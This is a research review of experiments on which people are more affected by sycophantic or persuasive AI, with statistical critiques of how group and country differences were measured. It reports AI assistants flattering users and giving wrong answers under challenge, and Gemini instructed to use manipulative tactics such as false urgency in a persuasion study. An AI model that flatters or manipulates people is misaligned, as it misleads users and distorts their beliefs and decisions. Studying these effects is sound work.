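change in polarisation = effect on people leaning up − effect on people leaning down

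Chats with the ordinary AI brought the two sides closer together, even though 62% of the considerations it raised, on average, supported the user's leaning. They lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of people leaning down by 0.103, so polarisation fell by 0.216. With the more sycophantic AI, the share of supportive considerations was 77% and polarisation fell by only 0.03, which was not significantly different from zero. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82% had expected chats with a sycophantic AI to increase polarisation.

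The ordinary AI moderated the choices of people who used AI at least weekly more than those of other participants (*p* = 0.02). This counts against the idea that frequent users are especially easy to push further in the direction they already favour. But it was one of five published comparisons between types of user, and the other four had *p*-values between 0.16 and 0.91. The result would not pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which would require the smallest of these five *p*-values to be below 0.01.

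The comparison between frequent and infrequent users is also hard to interpret because it measures the effect of an ordinary chat against no chat, which includes the effects of both useful information and sycophancy. Weekly users found the conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful, and they may have paid more attention to the AI's counterarguments, just as people who liked AI in the experiments on personal conflicts seem to have paid more attention to criticism. If so, a strongly sycophantic assistant might influence frequent users more than others. To find out, researchers would have to test whether switching from the ordinary to the more sycophantic AI has a larger effect on frequent users.

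In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, sycophancy reduced willingness to repair the conflict less among people who used AI more (*p* = 0.02), although this result did not survive correction either. Neither experiment supports the expectation that heavy users are more susceptible, though they may still be exposed to much more sycophancy.

Worrying about sycophancy did not seem to protect people. In the decision experiment, the effect of the ordinary AI was about the same whether or not participants named sycophancy as a major drawback of AI (*p* = 0.89). Awareness may matter more in personal disputes, where people have more to gain from hearing that they are right. The researchers caution that sycophancy could more strongly affect decisions involving people's identity or ego.

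### Social ties and prior trust

People with few close relationships might be more affected by an assistant that always takes their side. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in their three-week experiment, in which participants had 12 conversations with their assigned assistant about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People who used the sycophantic assistant came to see AI and close friends or family as more equal sources of advice. The gap between their inclination to consult each was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale than for users of the neutral assistant (*d* = 0.19).

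The researchers preregistered tests of whether effects on their main outcomes depended on people's social networks, agreeableness or prior trust in AI advice. None of these made a significant difference. Preregistration makes the result more credible, but the experiment could still miss sizeable differences. With about 680 people in the sycophantic and neutral groups together, the researchers could reliably detect a trait's influence only if the effect changed by at least about 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the trait. For example, if sycophancy had almost no effect on people with moderately strong social ties and twice the average effect on people with moderately weak ones, the experiment would be only just large enough to show it.

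The result for prior trust seems to conflict with the finding that people who like AI respond more, but the comparison conditions may explain the difference. If people who trust AI react more strongly to both affirmation and criticism, comparing a sycophantic assistant with a critical one would measure both reactions, while comparing it with a neutral one would measure only the reaction to affirmation. Any interaction with trust would then be smaller and harder to detect in the neutral comparison.

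In a shorter experiment with 391 people, frequency of AI use did not change how much support participants felt they received from the sycophantic assistant. In another, 592 people reported how much effort they expected it would take to be understood by someone they would normally turn to for advice. Sycophancy raised the expected effort (*d* = 0.18). The researchers describe this effect as more pronounced when that person was a friend or family member rather than a romantic partner, but the effect for friends and family was *d* = 0.21. Such a small increase over the overall effect is not evidence that the type of relationship matters. How close participants felt to the person made no significant difference.

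### Choosing a sycophantic assistant

Groups may also differ in how readily their members choose sycophancy, which affects their exposure to it rather than their susceptibility. In the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of participants picked the sycophantic assistant. They were more likely than the other participants to say their chosen assistant understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

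Preferences did not differ significantly by conversation topic or by the order in which people tried the assistants. The researchers did not publish comparisons by age, gender or politics. With 500 people, they could reliably detect a gap of about 12 percentage points between two groups of equal size, for example if 60% of women and 48% of men chose the sycophantic version.

In the decision experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by contrast, participants found the more sycophantic AI slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. However, the ordinary AI was already somewhat sycophantic, whereas the researchers in the choice experiment had removed affirming language from the neutral assistant's replies. People may like some affirmation but tire of more. A study comparing how often groups choose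 sycophancy should therefore offer several levels of it, since the groups may differ only in how much they want.

### Political attitudes, self-views and trust

Politics is an obvious place to look for group differences. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied conversations about political issues, with 1,083 Americans in their first study. Naveed and Fain summarise the result as more extreme attitudes and greater certainty. However, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, standard models had no effect on attitudes to the four polarised issues, while models made explicitly sycophantic or the opposite sometimes did.

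An average increase in extremity could come from the left, the right or both. To find out which, researchers would have to test whether sycophancy affects the left and right differently, using issues on which both sides have equal room to become more extreme.

Sycophancy may also change how people see themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this over three weeks and found no significant increase in how favourably people compared themselves with the average person (*d* = 0.06). Participants showed a slight tendency to rate themselves above the people in their own lives (*d* = 0.11, *p* = 0.08).

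Inflated self-views are an outcome of sycophancy, so they don't show whether people's self-esteem beforehand affects their susceptibility. People with low self-esteem may be more susceptible because they are especially eager for affirmation, or less susceptible because they find it hard to believe. Self-esteem was not among the traits that Cheng and colleagues or Ibrahim and colleagues tested. The closest trait tested was neuroticism, which tends to go with low self-esteem, and it produced no significant interaction in either the first experiment or the live chat. To test the effect of self-esteem directly, researchers would have to measure it before the conversation, because a flattering chat could change people's answers.

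Most experiments on trust are too small to compare groups of users. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studied 224 people's trust in AI and their attitudes to self-driving cars. According to the summary in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, agreement without flattery increased trust but left attitudes largely unchanged. With 224 people, researchers could reliably detect a difference in response between two equal groups of users only if it were at least about 0.75 standard deviations.

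Naveed and Fain's policy discussions had about 50 people for each version of the assistant. Comparing younger and older users of two versions would leave about 25 people in each of four groups, enough to reliably detect only differences above 1.1 standard deviations. On average, though, participants gave higher ratings for respect to a version that was far less reliable. When the researchers repeatedly challenged the versions' answers to factual questions, the most sycophantic one was accurate in 8.7% of cases, compared with 81.9% for the accuracy-first version.

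The table grades the evidence on whether each characteristic changes the effect of sycophancy.

| Moderator | Studies | Direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to AI | Cheng and colleagues; Ibrahim and colleagues | Larger effects on judgement in people who like AI; no significant difference by prior trust when the comparison was neutral | Moderate for giving more weight to an AI's verdict; weak for sycophancy alone |
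| Perceived objectivity of the adviser | Cheng and colleagues | Larger effects in people who saw the adviser as objective | Moderate for an association; cause unclear |
| Frequency or extent of AI use | *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*; Cheng and colleagues; Ibrahim and colleagues | If anything, heavier users were less polarised and their willingness to repair fell less | Weak |
| Gender | Cheng and colleagues | Larger increase in women's wish to return, in one experiment | Weak; an effect confined to one gender is very unlikely |
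| Age | Cheng and colleagues | Smaller increase in older people's trust, in one experiment | Weak |
| Agreeableness | Cheng and colleagues; Ibrahim and colleagues | Smaller effects on two ratings; no significant difference over three weeks | Weak |
| Strength of social ties | Ibrahim and colleagues | No significant difference | Weak; only large differences are unlikely |
| Self-esteem | No direct test in these experiments | Unknown | None |
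| Politics | No established interaction | Unknown | None |

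## Testing who is moved more by persuasive conversations

Experiments on persuasion by AI are much larger than those on sycophancy, so they should be better at detecting differences between groups. But most of their designers wanted to compare models and arguments, and have published far less about which people are persuaded. The best-documented difference is between people with different prior attitudes, and part of it arises because some people's starting attitudes leave them more room to move. The most repeated claim is that people who distrust AI are persuaded less.

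### The large experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom. Participants rated a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a fixed position, and rated it again. The persuasive conditions moved ratings an average of 9.4 points further than the control condition. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

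AI can also change what people do. In the first of the two petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. It also increased donations to the organisation behind the petition by 8 pence, which participants gave out of bonuses of between 50 pence and £4.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared newer models with campaign advertising. In the first experiment, with 12,988 participants, talking to an AI raised the share who agreed that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a video advertisement of up to a minute raised it by 13.5.

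The models differed enough to distort a comparison between groups. On the tuition question, Claude Sonnet 4 raised agreement by 22.4 points and Grok 4 by 18.8. Across both issues in the experiment, instructing a model to rely on information slightly strengthened Claude's effect but cut GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7 points. Two equally susceptible groups could therefore appear to differ by several points if one talked mostly to Claude and the other mostly to Grok. To avoid this, researchers need to assign models at random within each group.

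### Prior attitude and room to move

In the *Levers* experiments, people who initially disagreed with the AI's position moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants. If half of the participants disagreed at the start, the other half would have moved 3.6 points on average. This doesn't show that opponents are more open to persuasion, because their scores also had more room to rise. Someone who starts at 85 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 15 points, while someone who starts at 20 can rise by 80.

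The same limit can make groups seem to differ when they don't. Suppose younger people rate a rent cap at 70 out of 100 and older people at 30, and an AI moves everyone a fifth of the way towards the position it argues for.

| | Starting support | AI argues for the cap | AI argues against the cap | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 70 | +6 | −14 | 20 |
| Older people | 30 | +14 | −6 | 20 |

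Older people would look more than twice as susceptible as younger people if the AI argued only for the cap, but less susceptible than younger people if it argued only against it. Comparing the AI that argues for the cap with the one that argues against it gives the same effect in both age groups.

In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the AI argued only for the tuition policy and only against a higher minimum wage. Comparing Democrats and Republicans on either issue alone would therefore confuse the effect of party with the effect of how much room people had to move toward the AI's position. In their second experiment, with 6,157 people, the AI argued against whatever view each person held, so everyone had some room to move, but people with extreme views still had more than people with mild ones. Researchers can adjust for this remaining difference by adding a treatment × prior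 attitude term to the regression, which in effect compares people who start from the same position.

How much room people have to move also depends on the outcome measured, since a person who rates their support for a petition at 7 out of 7 can still be persuaded to sign it. Prior attitude matters for other reasons too. The petition experiments raised signing mostly among existing supporters, who may have been closer to acting.

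In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Among Harris supporters who were not yet certain to vote, the pro-Harris AI raised the stated likelihood of voting by 5.2 points compared with the pro-Trump AI. Among those who had already answered 100%, the difference was 0.5 points. A group in which nearly everyone plans to vote will therefore seem almost unaffected by attempts to mobilise it, because most of its members cannot give a higher answer.

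### Party, age and other traits

In the same experiment, the effect of AI conversations on people's likelihood of voting differed little by party. Talking to an AI that backed their own candidate, rather than the opponent, raised that likelihood by 2.2 points among Trump supporters and 2.1 points among Harris supporters. The standard error of the difference between these effects is about 0.8 points, so the true difference could be as large as 1.7 points, or about 80% of either effect.

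Lin and colleagues used causal forests to look for other differences in their Canadian and Polish election experiments. They measured preference between two candidates from 0 to 100 and compared people who had talked to an AI supporting one candidate with those whose AI supported the other. As in the rent-cap example, this design largely removes the problem of differences in how much room people have to move. In Poland, age was the most important of 18 traits, with smaller effects on older people. In Canada, general trust in AI was the most important of 19, with larger effects on people who trusted it more. They also tested gender, education, income and everyday use of AI in both countries, but none of these ranked first in either.

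These rankings are exploratory and based on how often the trees split on each trait. Some trait will rank first even if everyone responds alike. A trait with many possible values, such as age, offers more places to split than gender does, so a low rank for gender is weak evidence that men and women respond equally.

The samples were also small for comparing groups. In Canada, 766 people talked to the standard version of the AI. The average effect was 10 points, with a standard error of about 1.3. Comparing two equal halves of this sample would double the standard error to 2.6, so researchers could reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more. The forest had even less data for each step because it divided the sample.

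*Levers* collected data on participants' age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge and trust in AI, as well as how confident they were in their attitude and how important they considered the issue. It used this information to personalise the AI's arguments. The main article reports separate effects for people who initially disagreed, but not for groups defined by these traits.

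### Does distrust of AI make people resistant?

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) cites two studies for the claim that AI persuades people less if they distrust it. These are the study by Lin and colleagues and a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which an AI argued against conspiracy beliefs.

How to interpret such a result depends on when researchers asked about trust. People may have a better opinion of AI after it has persuaded them. If researchers asked only after the conversation, trust could correlate with persuasion even if trust had no influence on persuasion. Lin and colleagues asked beforehand, which rules out this explanation for their Canadian result.

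Trust is also less likely to have come first by luck, because earlier research had already pointed to it. If all 19 traits had been equally likely to come first, trust would have had about a 5% chance. Its real chance was probably somewhat higher, because traits with many values have an advantage.

Even if the relation is real, something other than distrust may protect people. People who distrust AI may also hold firmer opinions, be wary of anyone who argues with them, or write replies so short that the AI has little to respond to. Lin and colleagues estimated how the effect varied with trust while holding the other recorded traits, including age, education, political interest and use of AI, at their median values. Differences in these traits are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. But the recorded traits did not include firmness of opinion or general suspicion.

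People who distrust AI may resist its persuasion because they are suspicious in general. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a human or an AI persuader. If those who distrust AI resist both equally, their distrust of AI is probably not the reason, but it becomes a much more plausible reason if they resist only the AI.

### What the warning experiment adds

An experiment can make a random subset of participants suspicious of a particular conversation, though it can't randomly assign them a lifelong distrust of AI. Orchinik and Rand created this kind of suspicion with a short warning before the chat that language models can sound convincing without being accurate, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

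In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle of the scale. The warning reduced attitude change by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 points in the second, although the second result was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.053). Telling people which side the AI would take, in addition to warning them, made no significant difference.

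Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). When they pooled the results in points, the reduction was 2.06 points, about a quarter of the average change of 8.4 points among people who saw no warning. The two methods weight the experiments and topics differently, so the 48% estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Both methods show a clear reduction, and because people were randomly assigned to see a warning or not, the warnings must have caused it.

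The warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in generative AI, which participants rated before and after the conversation. The estimated fall was 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, and the confidence interval allows for a fall of at most 2.35. For a fall of 2.35 points to explain the 2.06-point reduction in persuasion, each point of lost trust would have to reduce persuasion by about 0.9 points (2.06 / 2.35). Someone who trusted AI 30 points less than average would then move about 26 points less, even though the average change without a warning was only 8.4 points. A lasting fall in general trust is therefore a very unlikely explanation. However, the second trust rating came after the conversation, so the researchers could have missed a brief fall that the conversation reversed.

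The experiment shows that suspicion of persuasion makes people harder to persuade. It doesn't show that general distrust of AI has the same effect, because people's trust changed little. In the second sycophancy experiment by Cheng and colleagues, believing that a reply came from an AI lowered people's moral trust in the adviser but barely changed how much the reply affected their judgement. The two experiments differ in subject and in the kind of trust they measured, but both cast doubt on the idea that a person's general trust in AI determines how much it influences them.

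People who distrust AI might still resist because they already suspect what others learn from the warning. If so, the warning should have little effect on them and a large effect on people who trust AI. Suppose that without a warning, trusting people move by 10 points and distrustful people by 5. If a warning reduces the trusting group's movement to 5 and leaves the distrustful group's unchanged, suspicion explains the difference between the groups. If it halves both, to 5 and 2.5, some other difference between the groups remains.

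Orchinik and Rand recorded trust beforehand and could run this test, but they report no results by level of trust. Their pooled estimate of the warning's effect has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If they split the participants into two equal groups, the difference in effect between the groups would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. The test could then reliably detect only a difference of about 3.8 points, nearly twice the average effect.

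### Small gains from personalisation

Another argument that people differ little comes from tests of personalised messages. If different people responded to very different arguments, an AI that knew someone's age, party and reasons for their views should be able to choose much better arguments for them. In the *Levers* experiments, personalisation added only 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5% of the average effect.

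Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing the models' replies. They gave some models each person's initial rating and written reasons for it. They trained others partly on conversations that included this information and nine further details, such as age and party. They also trained a reward model to use the same information when choosing the most persuasive of several replies. None of these methods added more than 1 point to the persuasive effect in any experiment.

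The inference fails because personalisation and susceptibility concern different things. Personalisation pays when different people need different messages. Susceptibility is the size of a person's response, and one person can respond more than another to every message. The simplest model of this kind is

effect = susceptibility of the person × strength of the message

In this model, the strongest message is best for everyone, so personalising messages gains nothing, however much people differ in susceptibility. The following table shows how many points each of two messages would move two equally large groups in each of two imaginary populations.

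| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Best message |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population, group A | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| First population, group B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Second population, group A | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Second population, group B | 6 | 10 | 2 |

In the first population, group A is three times as susceptible as group B, but a campaign would still do best by sending message 1 to everyone. In the second, the groups are equally susceptible on average. Sending everyone the same message, whichever it is, moves people by an average of 8 points, while sending each group its best message moves them by 10. Personalisation is therefore more persuasive than sending everyone the same message only in the second population, where neither group is more susceptible overall.

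In the *Levers* results, groups differed greatly in how far they moved, but personalisation added little. Under average conditions, people who initially disagreed moved 1.6 times as far as participants overall. The combination of model, training, instructions and personalisation that was most persuasive overall also worked very well on them, moving them 26.5 points compared with 15.9 for participants overall, or 1.7 times as far. Having more room to move towards the AI's position probably explains much of their larger response, but large group differences could also occur alongside small gains from personalisation for a trait such as age or trust in AI.

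The small gains from personalisation count against the idea that each group needs its own arguments, as does another result from the same experiments. Compared with telling the AI only to be as persuasive as possible, telling it to appeal to the audience's moral values made it less persuasive, while telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive.

But the gain from personalisation may underestimate how much tailoring matters. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, so even a model without a profile could learn about people's concerns and adapt to them. The comparison therefore measures only what the profile added. In Poland, Lin and colleagues also found no significant loss when they removed personalisation, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 2.9, compared with an average effect of 9.9. Personalisation could have contributed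 nothing or more than half of the effect.

### Variation between studies is not variation between people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, mostly from English-speaking countries, and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (*g* = 0.02, a version of *d* corrected for small samples). Its literature search ended in May 2025, so this average describes older models. The AI systems that Chen and colleagues tested later that year were more persuasive than campaign advertisements.

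The 12 estimates from these studies varied much more than chance would explain. The usual measure of this is *I*²:

*I*² = variance of true effects between studies / (variance of true effects between studies + typical sampling variance)

An *I*² of 76% means that the variance of the true effects is about 3.2 times the typical sampling variance (0.76 / 0.24). Because *I*² is a relative measure, larger studies, which have less sampling error, would produce a higher *I*² even if the true effects varied no more.

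Each estimate averages over everyone in a study, so the *I*² of 76% doesn't show how much people differ in how easily AI persuades them. Suppose that in every study the AI's lead over humans was large among young participants and zero among older ones. If all the studies had the same mix of ages, their averages would agree and *I*² would be zero. Conversely, *I*² could be very high if everyone responded alike but some studies used a weak model and others a strong one.

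The estimates also describe AI's lead over humans, which would be zero even in a very susceptible group if both persuaded it equally well.

Some of the studies used GPT-3 to write short messages, while others had Claude 3.7 hold conversations, and the subjects included vaccination, propaganda and a quiz. Hölbling and colleagues found that no single factor explained a significant share of the variance between studies, but the type of model, the format and the subject together explained 82% of it. However, with three types of model, two formats and three subject areas, their analysis had to estimate five differences from only 12 results, and an analysis that flexible can fit chance variation well.

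A meta-analysis could compare groups of people if it combined treatment-by-group interactions instead of average effects. For example, each study would have to report the difference in treatment effect between older and younger participants with the same starting attitude. Combining those differences would give a more precise estimate of how susceptibility varies with age, and *I*² could be used to check whether the age difference differed between studies.

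## Comparing countries

The largest multi-country experiment on AI persuasion found big differences between India and both the United Kingdom and the United States. But its published tests compare how often people in each country changed their minds or acted, including people who hadn't talked to the AI, so they don't show that the AI affected people in one country more than in another. Other experiments estimate an effect in each country, but they either use a different topic in each country or measure reactions other than persuasion.

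### Outcomes in India, the UK and the US

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). Each country had one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

Participants first gave a position from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy or how they would divide money between two funds. About a third then read flip cards with short arguments for one side. The others chatted for at least five turns with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In the "explicit steering" condition, Gemini was told to use manipulative tactics such as false urgency and appeals to guilt. In the "non-explicit steering" condition, it had the same kind of goal but was told not to invent facts or deceive. Because the flip cards were also one-sided,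 the experiment measures the AI's effect beyond that of one-sided written arguments, not its full persuasive effect.

The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if a person moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, and as flipped if the person crossed the midpoint to the AI's side. Participants could then sign a petition or, in the finance and health studies, ask to speak to an adviser. They could also donate their own bonus money, invest it in the portfolio they had chosen or spend it on a trial of a food supplement. Participants learned afterwards that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

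The table shows how often each outcome occurred in the three countries combined, first with flip cards and then with the explicitly manipulative AI.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 47% → 56% | 17% → 49% | 58% → 59% |
| Belief flipped | 31% → 49% | 35% → 65% | 46% → 55% |
| Signed petition or asked for adviser | 34% → 40% | 17% → 20% | 20% → 21% |
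| Gave up or risked bonus money | 12% → 15% | 52% → 62% | 10% → 11% |

Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. On policy, it used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% without those instructions, but it persuaded people about equally well either way. In the health study, Gemini without those instructions strengthened beliefs less often than the flip cards did (50% vs. 58%).

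The researchers also compared the countries on all four outcomes in all three domains. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. According to the article's text, 9 of 14 comparisons between the UK and the US were not significant, but its results table contains only 12, of which 7 were not significant.

### What the country comparisons measure

For these comparisons, the researchers combined all three conditions, including the flip cards. Suppose that in one country 20% of people sign a petition after reading flip cards and 30% after talking to the AI, while in another country the figures are 40% and 50%. If two thirds of the participants in each country talk to the AI, the combined rates are:

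| | Flip cards | AI | All participants | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 20% | 30% | 26.7% | 10 points |
| Second country | 40% | 50% | 46.7% | 10 points |

With about 1,100 people per country, a 20-point gap between the combined rates would be highly statistically significant, even though the AI raised signing by 10 points in both countries. The test can also miss a real difference. If 30% of people in one country signed regardless of what they had read, while in another the AI raised signing from 10% to 40%, the combined rate would be 30% in both. The seven non-significant comparisons between the UK and the US are therefore not evidence that Britons and Americans are equally susceptible.

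The health results suggest that habits unrelated to the AI explain much of the contrast with India. Talking to the AI barely changed how often people asked for an adviser or paid for a supplement, yet the researchers report that Indian participants did both more often than UK participants (*p* < 10⁻²⁶ for each). Indian participants were probably readier to do both in every condition. For the AI to have caused these gaps, it would have had to raise the rates steeply in India and lower them elsewhere by amounts that almost cancelled out, which is much less likely.

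Flipped beliefs, arguably the outcome closest to persuasion, differed least between countries. Of the six comparisons with India on flipped beliefs, two were not significant and four had *p*-values between 0.005 and 0.026. All 18 comparisons with India on other outcomes had *p*-values of about 0.0001 or less. But flips depend on where people start, because someone at 45 has to move only 6 points to cross the midpoint, while someone at 10 has to move 41. Strengthening is especially sensitive to response styles, since people who avoid the ends of a scale will rarely move halfway to one.

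Comparing susceptibility between countries requires the outcomes for each condition within each country. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* gives the AI's effects for all countries combined and each country's outcomes for all conditions combined, but not this breakdown. The researchers say they aim to release their data. In the company's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) promises the materials needed to run similar studies but does not mention participants' answers.

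Even with those answers, some comparisons would be weak. The two AI conditions together raised petition signing by 6 percentage points, but the samples in India and the UK are only large enough to reliably detect a difference in effect of about 12 points or more. The finance study is more promising because the AI raised the share of people with strengthened beliefs by 29 points, and the samples are large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 15 points or more between India and the UK.

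### Different questions in different countries

Even with a breakdown by country and condition, people in different countries would not have taken the same test, because the researchers adapted the policy and finance studies to each country. For policy, Indians discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage or gig workers' rights. Americans discussed public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or police facial recognition, and Britons discussed private school taxes, high-speed rail or facial recognition. Familiar issues make a study more realistic, but opinions about gig workers may be easier to change than opinions about private schools in any country. Facial recognition is the only issue that two countries share, so the cleanest policy comparison would cover only the Britons and Americans who discussed it, roughly a third of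 each sample.

The investments also differed. In the US and the UK, the cautious fund might gain 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one, compared with 12% and 5% in India.

The stakes also differed between countries. People could donate from a bonus of $3 in the US, £3 in the UK and ₹180 in India. In the investment task, Americans and Britons read that they could lose half of their stake, while Indians read that they could lose "part or all" of it, although the payout table limited the loss to half in all three countries. A difference in investing between India and the other two countries could therefore come from the warning. The health studies may offer the fairest comparison, because the published descriptions of the supplements are the same for every country, but the AI had little effect in those studies.

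Elections raise the same problem, since every country has different candidates. Lin and colleagues ran their experiments before the 2024 presidential election in the US and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The average effect on preference between the two candidates was about 10 points in both Canada and Poland.

The reported effects in the US are smaller. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump AI moved Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The site reports samples of more than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles.

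Part of the gap may come from how the figures were calculated. Those for Canada and Poland combine the effects of two AIs that persuaded people in opposite directions. If each US figure describes the effect of a single AI, the sum of the US figures, 5.4 points, is a fairer comparison. The effect in Canada and Poland was still nearly twice that. This comparison is rough because the US figures cover only people who talked to an AI that opposed their preferred candidate.

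How well voters already knew the candidates could plausibly explain the rest of the difference between countries. Trump had already been president for four years, so most Americans had settled opinions of him. Mark Carney in Canada and Karol Nawrocki in Poland had never held elected office before 2025, so an AI could tell voters more about them.

The party system could have the same effect. Supporters of smaller parties in Canada and Poland may have only a weak preference between the two leading candidates, while most American voters clearly prefer one. If the AI model changed between the US experiment and the later ones, that could also have contributed.

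Cultural differences explain the results less well. People usually consider Canada culturally closer to the United States than to Poland, but the Canadian effect was almost identical to the Polish one. This is weak evidence against a cultural explanation, because with one election per country, researchers can't separate the effect of culture from the effects of candidates, parties and timing. Adding participants would not solve this problem, since it would only make the estimates for the same three elections more precise.

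Researchers can separate the effect of the country from the effect of the particular vote by testing several votes in each country, or by asking the same question in every country, such as whether to raise the retirement age. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, mentions that Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Comparing such a vote with the presidential election would show how much the persuasive effect varies within one country.

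All of these results also come from participants who knew that the AI would try to change their minds (Nature Asia, 2025). Orchinik and Rand found that a warning makes people harder to persuade. If this knowledge made people in one country more suspicious than people in another, it could have produced part of the gap.

### Effects that reverse between countries

If the same change to an assistant had opposite effects in two countries, that would be stronger evidence of a national difference. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports opposite effects in Brazil and Japan, though on trust and engagement rather than persuasion.

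In a first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday topics such as food. Participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot 3.98 out of 5 on average for seeming human, compared with 3.29 in the US, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Everyone used the same chatbot, so these ratings don't show whether changing the chatbot would affect people differently across countries. Differences in how people use rating scales may also explain part of the gap.

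Ratings tended to be higher in countries culturally more distant from the US (a correlation of 0.52), but this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.13). With ten countries, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, researchers would need about 29 countries for an 80% chance of detecting it, no matter how many people they recruited in each.

In a second study, 2,400 people in the US, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil each talked to one of four versions of the chatbot. The researchers varied two features separately. One was a humanlike design, with a human name, emojis, informal language and uneven response times. The other was sociability, which included warmth, follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style. Participants rated the version with both features as more human than the version with neither, by 0.39 points on the 5-point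 scale.

Making the chatbot more humanlike did not make people trust it more on average. The researchers measured trust with a game in which participants could keep 100 points or send some to the chatbot. Any points sent tripled in value, and the chatbot decided how many to return. Participants sent almost exactly the same number of points to the most and least humanlike versions, but they wrote more messages to the most humanlike one (*d* = 0.25).

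In Brazil, humanlike features made people more inclined to use the chatbot again, see it as a friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, all three ratings fell when the chatbot had the humanlike design without the added sociability. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people in Japan, who are familiar with humanlike machines, may be quicker to notice inauthenticity.

That explanation is untested, and there are simpler ones. Japanese participants did not find even the version with both features significantly more human, so they may have disliked the emojis or the uneven response times rather than the attempt to seem human.

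The reversal is also uncertain. Each country had about 100 people per version, so the study could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.40 standard deviations within a country and differences of at least about 0.57 between two countries. The researchers published 108 estimates, one for each combination of six countries, three comparisons between versions and six outcomes. About five would be statistically significant by chance even if the features had no effect anywhere.

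Chance is less likely to produce two significant effects in opposite directions. If humanlike design raised an outcome in Brazil and lowered it in Japan, and both effects were barely significant, they would differ by about 2.8 standard errors. But the researchers could have found such a contrast between any of 15 pairs of countries. They describe the analysis as exploratory and caution against firm conclusions about individual countries.

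The samples may not be equally representative either. The researchers excluded 1,212 people, a third of participants, mostly for failing an attention check. If more people failed in one country than in another, the remaining participants in those countries would differ in how carefully they read.

The reversal does not show that Brazilians are more susceptible to sycophancy than Japanese people. The sociable version adapted to its users much as a sycophantic assistant might, but the researchers did not measure whether it agreed with people more or changed their opinions.

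### An effect that is significant in only one country

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) used the same design and wording in the US and the UK. They asked 1,800 people in each country to name an issue they cared about and imagine being contacted by a campaign that disagreed with them on it. They varied whether a person or a chatbot would make contact, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. Nobody had an actual conversation, so the experiment measures how people judge AI campaigning, not whether it changes their minds.

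Replacing a person with a chatbot had similar effects in both countries. People found contact by a chatbot less acceptable than contact by a person, by 0.58 points on a 7-point scale in the US and 0.55 in the UK. It also lowered their opinion of the organisation behind the campaign, by 0.55 points in the US and 0.48 in the UK. However, people in both countries were about as willing to talk to a chatbot as to a person. If they act as they say, disapproval of AI campaigning will not reduce exposure to it much in either country.

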